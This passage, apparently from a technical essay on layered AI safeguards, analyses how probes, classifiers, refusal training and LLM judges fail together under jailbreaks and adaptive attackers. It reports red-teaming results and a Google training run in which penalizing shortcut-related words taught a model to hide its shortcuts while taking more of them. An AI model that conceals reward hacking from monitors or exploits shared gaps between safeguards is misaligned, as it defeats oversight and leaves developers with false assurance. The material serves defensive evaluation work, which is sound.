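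The protection a probe adds therefore depends on why the model fails. Suppose a model answers 100 harmful requests, and a probe catches 95% of the requests whose harm is represented in the model's activations but only 10% of the rest. If the harm is represented in 80 of the requests, the probe misses 4 of those and 18 of the other 20, so 22 get past both the model and the probe. If it is represented in only 20, the probe misses 1 of those and 72 of the other 80, so 73 get past both, even though the probe and the number of requests the model answers are the same.

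### The right kind of miss rate

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers are a useful comparison because they did not read activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models as filters. One checked the request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it at any token. The "constitution" listed permitted and restricted kinds of content. A model without safety training wrote examples of each kind, which the team then varied by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.

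In an automated test, the protected model alone refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts, and the model with classifiers refused more than 95%. These are the results that Anthropic later summarized as a fall in the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. An attempt that succeeds against the complete system must have got past the model as well, so the classifiers' miss rate on the attempts that the model didn't stop is

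P(filter misses | model answers) = 4.4% / 86% ≈ 5.1%

This is a miss rate on answered requests, the kind that gives a joint miss rate without any assumption of independence.

However, the 5.1% comes only from jailbreaks about chemical weapons, the subject that Sharma and colleagues had built that version of the classifiers to block. They kept the test attempts out of the training data, but the classifiers had still learned from many other jailbreaks. The figure doesn't show how the classifiers would handle an ordinary user's indirect question, another subject or an agent's actions. It also counts refusals, so some of the 86% may have been answers of little use.

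The test also doesn't show how strongly the two layers' errors correlate, because the model stopped too few attempts to reveal much of a difference. Even if the classifiers had caught every attempt that the model refused, the correlation coefficient φ would have been only about 0.09.

Anthropic invited 405 participants to try to make a model guarded by an early version of the classifiers answer ten dangerous questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. That version also refused so many harmless requests that no company would want to sell it. Anthropic later reported that its bug bounty for the first generation of classifiers did find one attack that worked across many questions.

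One apparent success in the early test came from a software bug rather than a classifier error. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it, so the user received text that the filter had correctly identified as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure among the project's lessons, since even a perfect classifier is useless if the surrounding software doesn't act on its output. Tests that score only the classifier can't detect this kind of failure.

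### A probe and a separate classifier together

The second generation, which Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the same two-stage design as Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter. The probe reads activations from every layer of Sonnet. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

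Each z is a score before σ turns it into a probability, so it can be any positive or negative number. A large score from either filter can outweigh a small score of the opposite sign from the other. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic had outsiders attack each version. The table shows the number of high-risk attacks they found. An attack was high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

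| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to first generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, separate input and output checks | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The savings are beyond doubt, but the falling counts of high-risk attacks are weaker evidence of a safety gain than they appear. If the system with the probe were as easy to beat as the first generation, attackers would find about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards along the way.

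The evidence that probes and separate classifiers make different errors comes from about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous answers. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by each filter's score and compared the rankings. The Haiku classifier's ranking was less similar to the probe's than to that of another, smaller classifier. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two classifiers helped only modestly.

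The probe and the classifiers learned from the same kind of data, and the probe's training labels came from another Constitutional Classifier, one fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. If shared training data leads to shared gaps, the three filters should have had much the same gaps. The probe's errors still differed, which suggests that changing what a filter reads can diversify errors even when the data and labels stay the same.

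However, a correlation between rankings covers the whole range of scores, while a developer cares mostly about the attacks that neither filter flags. It also leaves out the model's own refusals. The attack success rate is more informative about those, because an attack counted as a success only if the model gave a harmful answer and the filter never flagged the exchange. The rate therefore measures how often the model and the filter failed together. With the probe as the only filter, it was about 1.4%, almost as low as with the Haiku classifier.

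This probe did well where Karne's did badly, partly because it was trained for one subject and could monitor the answer as well as the request. The kind of attack probably matters too. Attacks that break a model's refusals often leave intact its representation of what the attacker wants, because the model needs that to answer. In Karne's study, indirect requests lowered the harm reading without anyone attacking the model. But the two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

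The two-stage design also makes the separate classifier depend on the model, as the probe does, because the classifier never receives an exchange if the model's internal activations make it look thoroughly harmless.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google also uses probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations, using only the user's side of the conversation. They found that a probe can miss harm that is clearly detectable in the activations because of how it combines the scores of many tokens.

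The most basic method averages them:

f = (1/n) × Σ (w · x_j)

where x_j is the list of activations at token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that each score 10, and the user attaches 900,000 tokens of harmless code that each score −1. The average is still about −1, and the probe sees nothing wrong. When Kramár and colleagues tested prompts of roughly this length, the averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks.

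Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average solves this problem, but among 900,000 harmless tokens a few are likely to score high by chance. The probe that Google selected for further tests calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares these methods with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to classify the same text.

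| Filter | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues could also have fixed the averaging problem by training on long prompts, but that made training 22 times as expensive. They trained all the probes in the table on short prompts.

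To produce the rewritten attacks, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword harmful requests to make their aim less obvious, and used an automatic grader to check that the replies would still be harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these attacks, compared with 8.6% of short attacks in their original wording. The rewording may have made the harm less visible in the activations, though the team didn't test that explanation. Gemini Flash, which reads the text rather than the activations, missed half as many. But of the five kinds of attack in the study, this was the hardest for both filters. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the filters' difficulty functions overlap despite their different inputs.

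The team then used the probe alone for clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Gemini Flash. Flash read about 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer weighted errors than either filter alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. Unlike Anthropic's probe, which can only escalate, Google's can flag a prompt without a second check.

These percentages cover all the attacks in each set, including any that Gemini would refuse, so they can't be used to calculate a joint miss rate. A probe's miss rate depends only partly on the model it reads. The averaging probe and the selected probe read the same model, but one missed 33 times as many long attacks as the other.

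### Refusal with more than one pathway

A probe works around a model that registers harm and answers anyway, but developers can also try to repair the refusal itself. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that refusal in current models is what engineers call fail-open, like a door that unlocks when the power goes out. A fail-closed door stays locked. Several features inside a model contribute to refusal, but suppressing just one disabled it in all four models they examined. Six quite different jailbreaks all weakened that feature, by up to 83%.

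Their remedy is to train refusal several times. They find the direction in the activations that the model relies on to refuse, remove it while the model processes harmful requests, and train the model to refuse without it. Then they find the new direction the model now relies on, remove both directions, and train again. To keep the model from refusing everything, they also train it to respond to harmless requests as it did originally. Across five models, this reduced the success rate of the six jailbreaks by 90% to 97%, to an average of 1.6%. The models still complied with 88.5% of harmless requests in a test of excessive refusal.

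Coalson and Hong call the resulting pathways independent because the others can still produce a refusal when one is removed. Reliability engineers use the word for a stronger property, that one component's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The pathways may not have it, since they all learned from the same 5,000 harmful prompts and may all depend on some earlier step that detects harm. If so, a request that gets past this step would trigger none of them.

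Training a model this way might also make a probe less useful, because both defenses work mainly on harm that the model's activations mark. The earlier model answered 100 harmful requests, and its activations marked the harm in 80 of them. With the probe, there were 22 joint misses. If better refusal training stops 72 of the 80 and none of the other 20, the model answers only 28 requests, but an average of 18.4 still get past the probe. The model's own misses fall by 72%, but joint misses fall by only 16%. The same probe now misses 66% of the harmful requests the model answers, up from 22%.

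### Using the filter's verdicts in training

The same shift can be much larger when the filter guides the training. If a company already has a filter that recognizes bad behavior, it's natural to penalize the model whenever the filter flags something. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a related step for future work, feeding the classifier's signals into how the model generates its answers.

Suppose a model commits 500 obvious violations and 500 subtle ones over some period, and the filter catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The company then trains the model on the filter's verdicts. Since the model gets a penalty only when the filter catches a violation, assume that training removes the same percentage of each kind as the filter catches.

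| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious violations | 500 | 50 |
| Subtle violations | 500 | 450 |
| Flagged by the filter | 500 | 90 |
| Missed by the filter | 500 | 410 |
| Filter's miss rate | 50% | 82% |

The training has reduced the number of violations that get past both layers by 90. But the filter, though unchanged, now misses 82% of the remaining violations, up from 50%. A company that multiplied the halved number of violations by the old miss rate would expect 250 to get past both layers, when 410 actually do. One that judged its progress by the number of flags would see an 82% drop, even though the number of violations getting past both layers fell by only 18%.

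The calculation is Eckhardt and Lee's formula in another setting. Let θ be the chance that the filter misses a given kind of violation. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often the filter catches it, then θ is also the share of that kind that survives in the model. The joint miss rate is therefore the average of θ², just as for two programs from one population:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ) = 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41

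So the trained model's difficulty function has come to resemble the filter's. Across the original 1,000 violations, the correlation φ between the model's misses and the filter's is 0.64. A different training signal that removed half of the violations the filter catches and half of those it misses would also have left 500, but the filter would have missed only 250 of them.

A company can also produce this effect without penalties if it uses the filter to screen examples of good behavior and trains the model on whatever passes. The filter's misses then become examples for the model to imitate. Coalson and Hong used a simple screen of this sort, keeping model-written refusals only if they contained typical refusal phrases. A reply that apologized and then helped could in principle have passed.

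### When training changes the behavior's appearance

The example assumes that the 450 obvious violations removed by training disappear entirely. But training can also turn an obvious violation into a subtle one, which avoids the penalty just as well. If 100 of the 450 became subtle instead, the filter would miss 500 violations in all, the same number as before training. Safety would not have improved, even though the number of flags would have fallen by 80%.

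Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by trial and selection, to help generate test attacks. The scoring counted a missing reply as a success, so in early runs the system sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server. The team noticed the crashes and changed the scoring to count a missing reply as a failure. A company that relies on its filter alone to detect such problems might not notice them.

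The best-documented cases involve the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers can monitor this reasoning for signs of intent to cheat on a task. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that penalizing a model for such signs could teach it to leave them out of its reasoning and keep cheating.

Google found the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent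 Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

A monitor that searched for telltale words would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse. If the suspicious features track the number of shortcuts, the shortcuts that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable Google run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

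The run was small and didn't contribute to any product, and it shows how one penalty affected one model. Its numbers can't go straight into the example with obvious and subtle violations, because Google doesn't say how many shortcuts would have occurred without the penalty on the reasoning. Still, the run went beyond the selection effect, which alone would have left fewer violations in total, with a larger share of them hard to see. In this run, the signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased.

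Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It can still penalize shortcuts it finds in the finished work. Doing so may also make the remaining shortcuts harder to find, depending on the check used, because a model can learn to satisfy a flawed check on its work as readily as a flawed check on its reasoning.

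## Attackers who search for the shared gap

Training a model against a filter can unintentionally move the model's misses toward the filter's blind spots. An attacker looks for the same overlap on purpose, which changes what a developer needs to measure. A joint miss rate is an average over cases, weighted by how often each kind occurs. In ordinary traffic those weights depend on what users ask, but during an attack the attacker chooses them.

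Suppose 99% of harmful requests are crude and 1% are skillful, and a filter misses 2% of the crude ones and 40% of the skillful ones. The developer can add a second filter just like it, or one with the opposite strengths, which misses 40% of the crude requests and 2% of the skillful ones. If misses are independent within each kind of request, the joint miss rates are:

| | Ordinary mix | Skillful requests only |
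|---|---|---|
| Two similar filters | 0.2% | 16% |
| Two filters with opposite strengths | 0.8% | 0.8% |

On ordinary traffic, the similar filters look four times as safe as the other pair, and their φ is only 0.06. When attackers send only skillful requests, the similar filters let through 20 times as many as the other pair. Their joint miss rate is then 80 times as high as on ordinary traffic, but their φ falls to zero because all the requests are equally hard.

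Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discussed this problem for programs that watch a network for break-ins. They recommended measuring each program separately on each type of attack, because attackers control the mix of types. A developer with these figures can recalculate the joint miss rate for any mix. Attackers who switch between known types can't raise that rate above the highest rate for a single type, though they may invent a type that nobody has measured.

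### Trying more than once

Many tests of defenses use a fixed list of harmful prompts and try each one once. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how much such tests overstate protection. They tested two small open models on 300 harmful goals from a public test set, first with fixed prompts and then with an automated attacker that could try each goal up to ten times.

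The layered defense marks the user's text as data, adds a safety reminder, and then has the model check its own answer in a fresh context. The table compares this defense with the reminder alone and the marking alone, showing the share of goals for which each system gave a harmful answer.

| Defense | Qwen2.5, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5, ten tries | Llama 3.1, fixed prompts | Llama 3.1, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
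| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| User's text marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defense did best throughout, although its lead over the reminder on Llama with ten tries could be due to chance. On Llama, the fixed prompts gave no reason to prefer the reminder to the marking, but the attacker got past the marking about twice as often as the reminder.

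Most of the rise on Qwen came from repeated tries. In a sample of 100 goals, the fixed prompts beat the layered defense on 11, an attacker that never saw the model's replies beat it on 41, and one that did see them beat it on 48. But the ten tries were not independent. If each had succeeded 9.7% of the time regardless of the goal, the attacker would have succeeded on 64% of the goals. It succeeded on only 45%, presumably because some goals fail on every try.

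The reminder and the marking also failed on many of the same goals. On Qwen, the attacker got past the reminder on 73% of the goals where it got past the marking, compared with 60% of all goals (φ of about 0.3). Bayoumi and colleagues point out that both defenses need the model to follow an added instruction. The check on the answer doesn't depend on that instruction, and it cut Qwen's rate of harmful answers on the fixed prompts from 18.3% to 9.7%. But the model is checking its own answer, so the check relies on the model's judgment, which may be why the layered defense held up so much better on Llama.

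An earlier version of the defense protected only requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier missed 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

### Three ways to fail together

When people say that two defenses "fail together", they may mean quite different things. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions:

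- Are the same harmful goals reachable past each defense, if the attacker can write a different prompt for each?
- Do two defenses miss the same prompt?
- What gets through the assembled stack when someone attacks it as a whole?

Suppose an attacker who wants working ransomware finds one prompt that gets past defense A but not B, and another that gets past B but not A. Whether the two defenses together are safe depends on whether a third prompt gets past both. The attacker wasn't searching for that prompt when attacking each defense separately.

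Testing both defenses on the same prompts doesn't rule out a shared gap, because an attacker may find one by searching beyond the test. Defenses can also affect each other when they run together. If one adds instructions to the prompt, for example, the model may give a different answer, which changes the text that an output filter checks. The combination might therefore stop a prompt that each defense misses alone, or miss one that each stops alone.

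Alotaibi and Ahmed confused these questions in an earlier version of their study, which described defenses as failing "on the same inputs" although each defense had faced prompts written specifically for it. They withdrew that wording, and the later version measures all three kinds of overlap.

### Seven safeguards and no safeguard

The study used 100 harmful goals and two older open models, Vicuna-7B, which refuses relatively little, and Llama 2, which refuses readily. Four of the seven safeguards were filters with an adjustable threshold: two activation probes (one reading an early layer of the model, the other a middle layer), a filter that flags text to which the model assigns low probability, and a simple statistic about unusual tokens. The fifth was a guard model that checked both requests and answers. The other two block nothing themselves. One is a system prompt that encourages refusal.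 The other sends the model several slightly altered copies of the user's prompt and returns either a refusal or a compliant answer, whichever is more common among the responses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately, using full knowledge of that safeguard to search for prompts. They repeated everything three times and counted a goal as reached only if the model gave a harmful answer and the safeguard let it through.

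The attack involves chance and doesn't reach exactly the same goals every time, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran it three times against Vicuna with no safeguard. The φ between runs averaged 0.62. Two safeguards that did nothing would show about the same φ when attacked separately, so only a φ well above 0.62 would suggest a weakness that comes from the safeguards.

No pair was clearly above the control. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs exceeded the control's 0.62, but by at most 0.026, while the three comparisons between unprotected runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. This margin is measured against the repeated attacks, not against the φ predicted from the difficulty of the goals. When a person's judgments replaced the automatic grader's on a sample of the answers, none of the 15 pairs exceeded the control.

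Much of the overlap arises because some goals are easier to reach than others whatever the safeguard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the attack reached each goal with no safeguard. On Vicuna, this lowered the average φ of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, removing 71% of the association. On Llama 2, it lowered φ from 0.285 to 0.187, removing only 34%. The adjustment was of little use on Llama 2 because the attack succeeded so rarely that φ between unprotected runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

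These results don't show that good safeguards have different gaps. Five of the six safeguards other than the guard model barely changed the attack's success rate on Vicuna, so their results should resemble the control. Each result also includes the model's own refusals, which all the safeguards share. Pairs that included the guard model had a much lower φ, between 0.01 and 0.11, but the guard stopped nearly everything in this attack, which limits how high φ can be. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works only where safeguards fail fairly often.

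### Perfect correlation from doing nothing

To find out whether safeguards miss the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one run of all eight searches and tested every safeguard on all of them. They also gave the prompts to Vicuna with no safeguard.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | φ with the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0 | 1.00 |
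| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.00 |
| Unusual-token statistic | 7 | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.94 |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 0.65 |
| Majority over altered copies | 0 | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.07 |

The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1 with each other because neither blocked anything, so both sets of results were simply those of unprotected Vicuna. The next two safeguards in the table blocked so little that they also came close to a perfect match. All four had thresholds meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting they blocked few or none of these attacks. A developer who didn't compare them with the unprotected model might conclude that four different mechanisms share a deep flaw, when the first thing to check is their thresholds.

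The table also gives a rough measure of whether the guard model and the model's own training fail on the same prompts. Vicuna answered 588 of the 800 prompts harmfully. Based on the published rates, the guard missed about 11 of these (1.9%) and 3 of the other 212 (1.4%). It did about equally well on both groups, unlike the guards in Karne's study. But 14 misses are too few to show much about how the two layers' failures would overlap under an attack that the guard handled less well.

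A high block rate can be as misleading as a low one. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but its φ with the unprotected model was 0.965 because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The unusual-token statistic blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded, and its φ was 0.52.

### What got through the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked several stacks as a whole. For comparison, they calculated what a developer might predict from the separate tests, by counting only the goals that the attack had reached past every member individually. The results for Vicuna are:

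| Stack | Got through | Predicted from separate tests | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Improbable-text filter and unusual-token statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Unusual-token statistic and majority over altered copies | 66% | 59% | 65% |

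The full stack let too little through for the comparison to show much. In the other five combinations, more got through than predicted. Six safeguards together improved on the best single one by about 7 percentage points, compared with the 17 predicted from the separate tests. No pair performed better than the stronger of its two safeguards alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attack could also explain much of them. Even two safeguards that do nothing would produce a gap. Each separate attack on Vicuna reaches 74% of the goals, and with a φ of 0.62, about 67% are reached by both. A developer would therefore predict 67% for the useless pair, but a single attack on it would reach 74%. This 7-point gap is about the same size as those for the real pairs. With six separate attacks, bad luck removes more goals from the prediction,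 making it even more optimistic.

A developer can't get the stack's miss rate by attacking each safeguard separately and counting the goals that got past all of them, because a goal that one attack missed may still succeed in the next. On Llama 2, too, more goals got past the six safeguards than predicted, 6.3% compared with 1.3%. The refusal prompt alone let through 5.3%. With the guard model added, none of 300 attempts succeeded, though a longer search might have found one that did.

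### Harmless requests that only the stack refuses

Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful goals. Vicuna refused 8% of them with no safeguards. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, 60% of the prompts were refused under at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83%.

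Chance in the attack can't explain this gap, because no one was searching for an attack. The stack refused every prompt that any member refused, plus 23 that no member refused by itself. The two safeguards that change the model's input probably caused these extra refusals. Vicuna might answer a harmless question when told to be cautious, and answer slightly garbled copies of it without that instruction, but refuse the garbled copies when told to be cautious.

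The members' false alarms overlapped. If they had been independent, the separate tests would have predicted 81% instead of 60%. But in the assembled stack, interactions between the safeguards canceled the benefit of this overlap. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the prediction was 90% and the stack refused 398.

Both sets of harmless prompts are much harder than everyday use, but they show how little a threshold guarantees. The middle-layer probe, which was supposed to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions, flagged 26% of the 100 harmless counterparts. Bayoumi and colleagues found a smaller increase in false alarms with their two-part defense, which raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The added instructions caused most of these refusals. Checking the answer,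 the part of the defense that helped most against attacks, accounted for only 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama.

### A second kind of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate attacks on Vicuna with a different automated method, which made about a thirtieth as many tries. Most safeguards let less through, as one would expect, but the guard model let more through.

| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack |
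|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Majority over altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |

The refusal prompt had no visible benefit against the first attack, so anyone choosing on that basis would drop it and keep the guard model. Against the second attack, the refusal prompt was the most effective of the seven, and the guard was hardly better than no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that 81% of these attempts still failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard in place. Because the searches ran separately, the difference doesn't measure the guard's effect exactly, but it is far smaller than the first attack suggested.

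The main finding about correlation also held under the second attack. Repeated runs of that attack agreed with one another at a φ of about 0.30, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.03. But the values of φ and the strengths of the safeguards differed greatly from those under the first attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that such figures describe a particular combination of stack, attacker and model. A developer can learn little about the next attacker from a φ reported without the attack that produced it.

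### Whether correlation matters against an intelligent adversary

Some people go further and argue that correlation doesn't matter in security. Eckhardt and Lee's theory assumes that cases arrive from some fixed mix, even if nobody knows what it is, but an intelligent attacker chooses the cases. If every layer misses even one kind of request, the attacker will look for it, so its rarity in ordinary traffic is no protection. If the layers share no obvious gap, the attacker may still be able to create a request that exploits a different weakness in each. On this view, a developer should build one layer strong enough to withstand attack instead of measuring how much the failures of several weak layers overlap.

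Littlewood and Strigini considered an older version of this objection, that anyone who can defeat one defense can easily defeat two copies of it. They argued that this depends on the attack. If an attacker has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each of several servers, the effort grows in proportion to the number of servers. If all the servers have the same back door, breaking into the additional ones takes almost no extra effort. And if damage to one server can corrupt the rest, each new server gives the attacker another way in.

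They also argued that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, because the defender doesn't know who will attack, how, or when an attack will succeed. One measure they suggested is the average time until the first successful break-in.

Correlation affects that time. Suppose two layers each miss one attempt in a hundred, and an attacker makes varied attempts at random until one gets past both:

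| φ | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 920 |
| 1 | 100 |

Real attackers learn as they go, so they may need far fewer attempts. But their search tends to take longer when fewer of the attempts available to them would get past every layer. So even if every stack has some gap, how hard it is to find matters. Anthropic makes this kind of claim about Fable 5, saying that the model's safety mechanisms are individually imperfect but together make it "very difficult to misuse".

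There is some evidence that attacks now take more effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading companies' safeguards by trying to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer a wide range of requests related to biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Between the two releases, several companies had added layers, but they had also improved refusal training and begun fixing jailbreaks faster, so layering can't explain the whole increase. AISI had still broken every system it had tested.

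The protection also varies a great deal between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports what it would cost to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, which would deter few serious attackers. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks tested, though they may fail in a longer test.

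Finding a jailbreak may not always take hours of expert work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. An attacker also has to find a jailbreak only once to reuse it. Littlewood and Strigini note that after the first success, intruders may exploit a hole intensively until someone fixes it. A jailbreak that works on many requests is therefore much more valuable than the effort of finding it suggests, unless the company notices and responds quickly. However, it may not work on other systems. In Bayoumi and colleagues' tests, only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked in a single try on Llama with the same defense.

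Adding layers can't make up for a serious flaw in what they share. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller that sends encrypted messages over three channels, where an attacker must control two to cause an accident. Using a different key for each channel could greatly increase the attacker's effort, but it didn't compensate for substantial weaknesses in the encryption. Extra channels also gave eavesdroppers more targets, since breaking any one channel was enough to read the messages.

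An extra safeguard that changes how the model behaves may also give an attacker something new to exploit. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 prompts from the search against the majority-vote safeguard on Llama 2. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 42 and the protected one to 53. The difference could be chance, but the safeguard didn't help. Unlike a filter that only blocks, a majority vote can select a harmful answer that the original prompt would not have produced, if altering the prompt makes the model less likely to refuse it.

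The objection is weakest where nobody is attacking. Karne's indirect requests got past both layers without any search for a common gap, and a coding agent can delete the only copy of a database while trying to help. The agent isn't looking for errors its gate will miss, so the joint miss rate on its normal work is the right measure of that risk. A test with a determined attacker would measure a different risk, and could lead a company to focus on cases the agent will never encounter.

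## Fixed rules beside model-based judges

Companies that gate their agents' actions often combine layers that work in different ways, and text patterns and language models are very different. A pattern that blocks any command to drop a database will do so however good the agent's reason sounds, while a language model may allow the command because of that reason. But the model may flag an everyday copy command that is about to put customer records in a public folder, which no pattern covers. If the cases that are hard for each gate are easy for the other, the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula would be near zero or even negative.

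In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang tested a rule layer and four LLM judges on 1,119 labeled agent actions. According to the labels, a gate should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. The rule layer is a set of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a program that checks agents' actions before they run. The judges are GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each judge received the action and the tool involved, rated five kinds of risk and chose one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review, which sends the action to a person. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates, so the results show mistakes on fixed cases and are weak evidence of how the gates would perform against a determined attacker.

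The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 1.3%. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so if its misses were independent of Opus's, both models would have missed 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%. Haiku missed about half of the actions that Opus missed, while the rules missed only 12% of them, close to the 13.4% they missed overall.

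The table gives the counts for these layers and Sonnet, with "review" treated as a catch. The expected numbers are calculated from the layers' separate miss rates.

| Pair | Missed separately | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Haiku | 75 and 59 | 9 | 8 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 7 | 8 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 75 and 95 | 10 | 13 | 2.13 | 1.06 |
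| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 29 | 6 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 43 | 10 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 49 | 10 | 1.21 | 1.12 |

### How many layers a stack is worth

The last two columns use a measure that Yang calls multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If n independent layers each missed a share g of cases, a share gⁿ would get past all of them. The formula gives the n for which gⁿ equals the observed joint miss rate. For Haiku and Opus, it is ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054), or 1.32, so the second judge adds about as much as a third of an independent layer. The rules and Opus come to slightly more than two layers because they missed slightly fewer actions together than they would have if they were independent.

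The measure can exceed one even if a layer adds nothing. Suppose one layer misses 50% of cases, another misses 1%, and the first misses everything the second does. The joint miss rate is 1%, the same as for the second layer alone, but g is about 0.071 and n is 1.74. A reader could mistake this for nearly two layers. Yang therefore reports a floor next to each value, ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g), which is what n would be under complete dependence. In the table the floors are close to one, so the gap between the two kinds of pair doesn't come from unequal miss rates.

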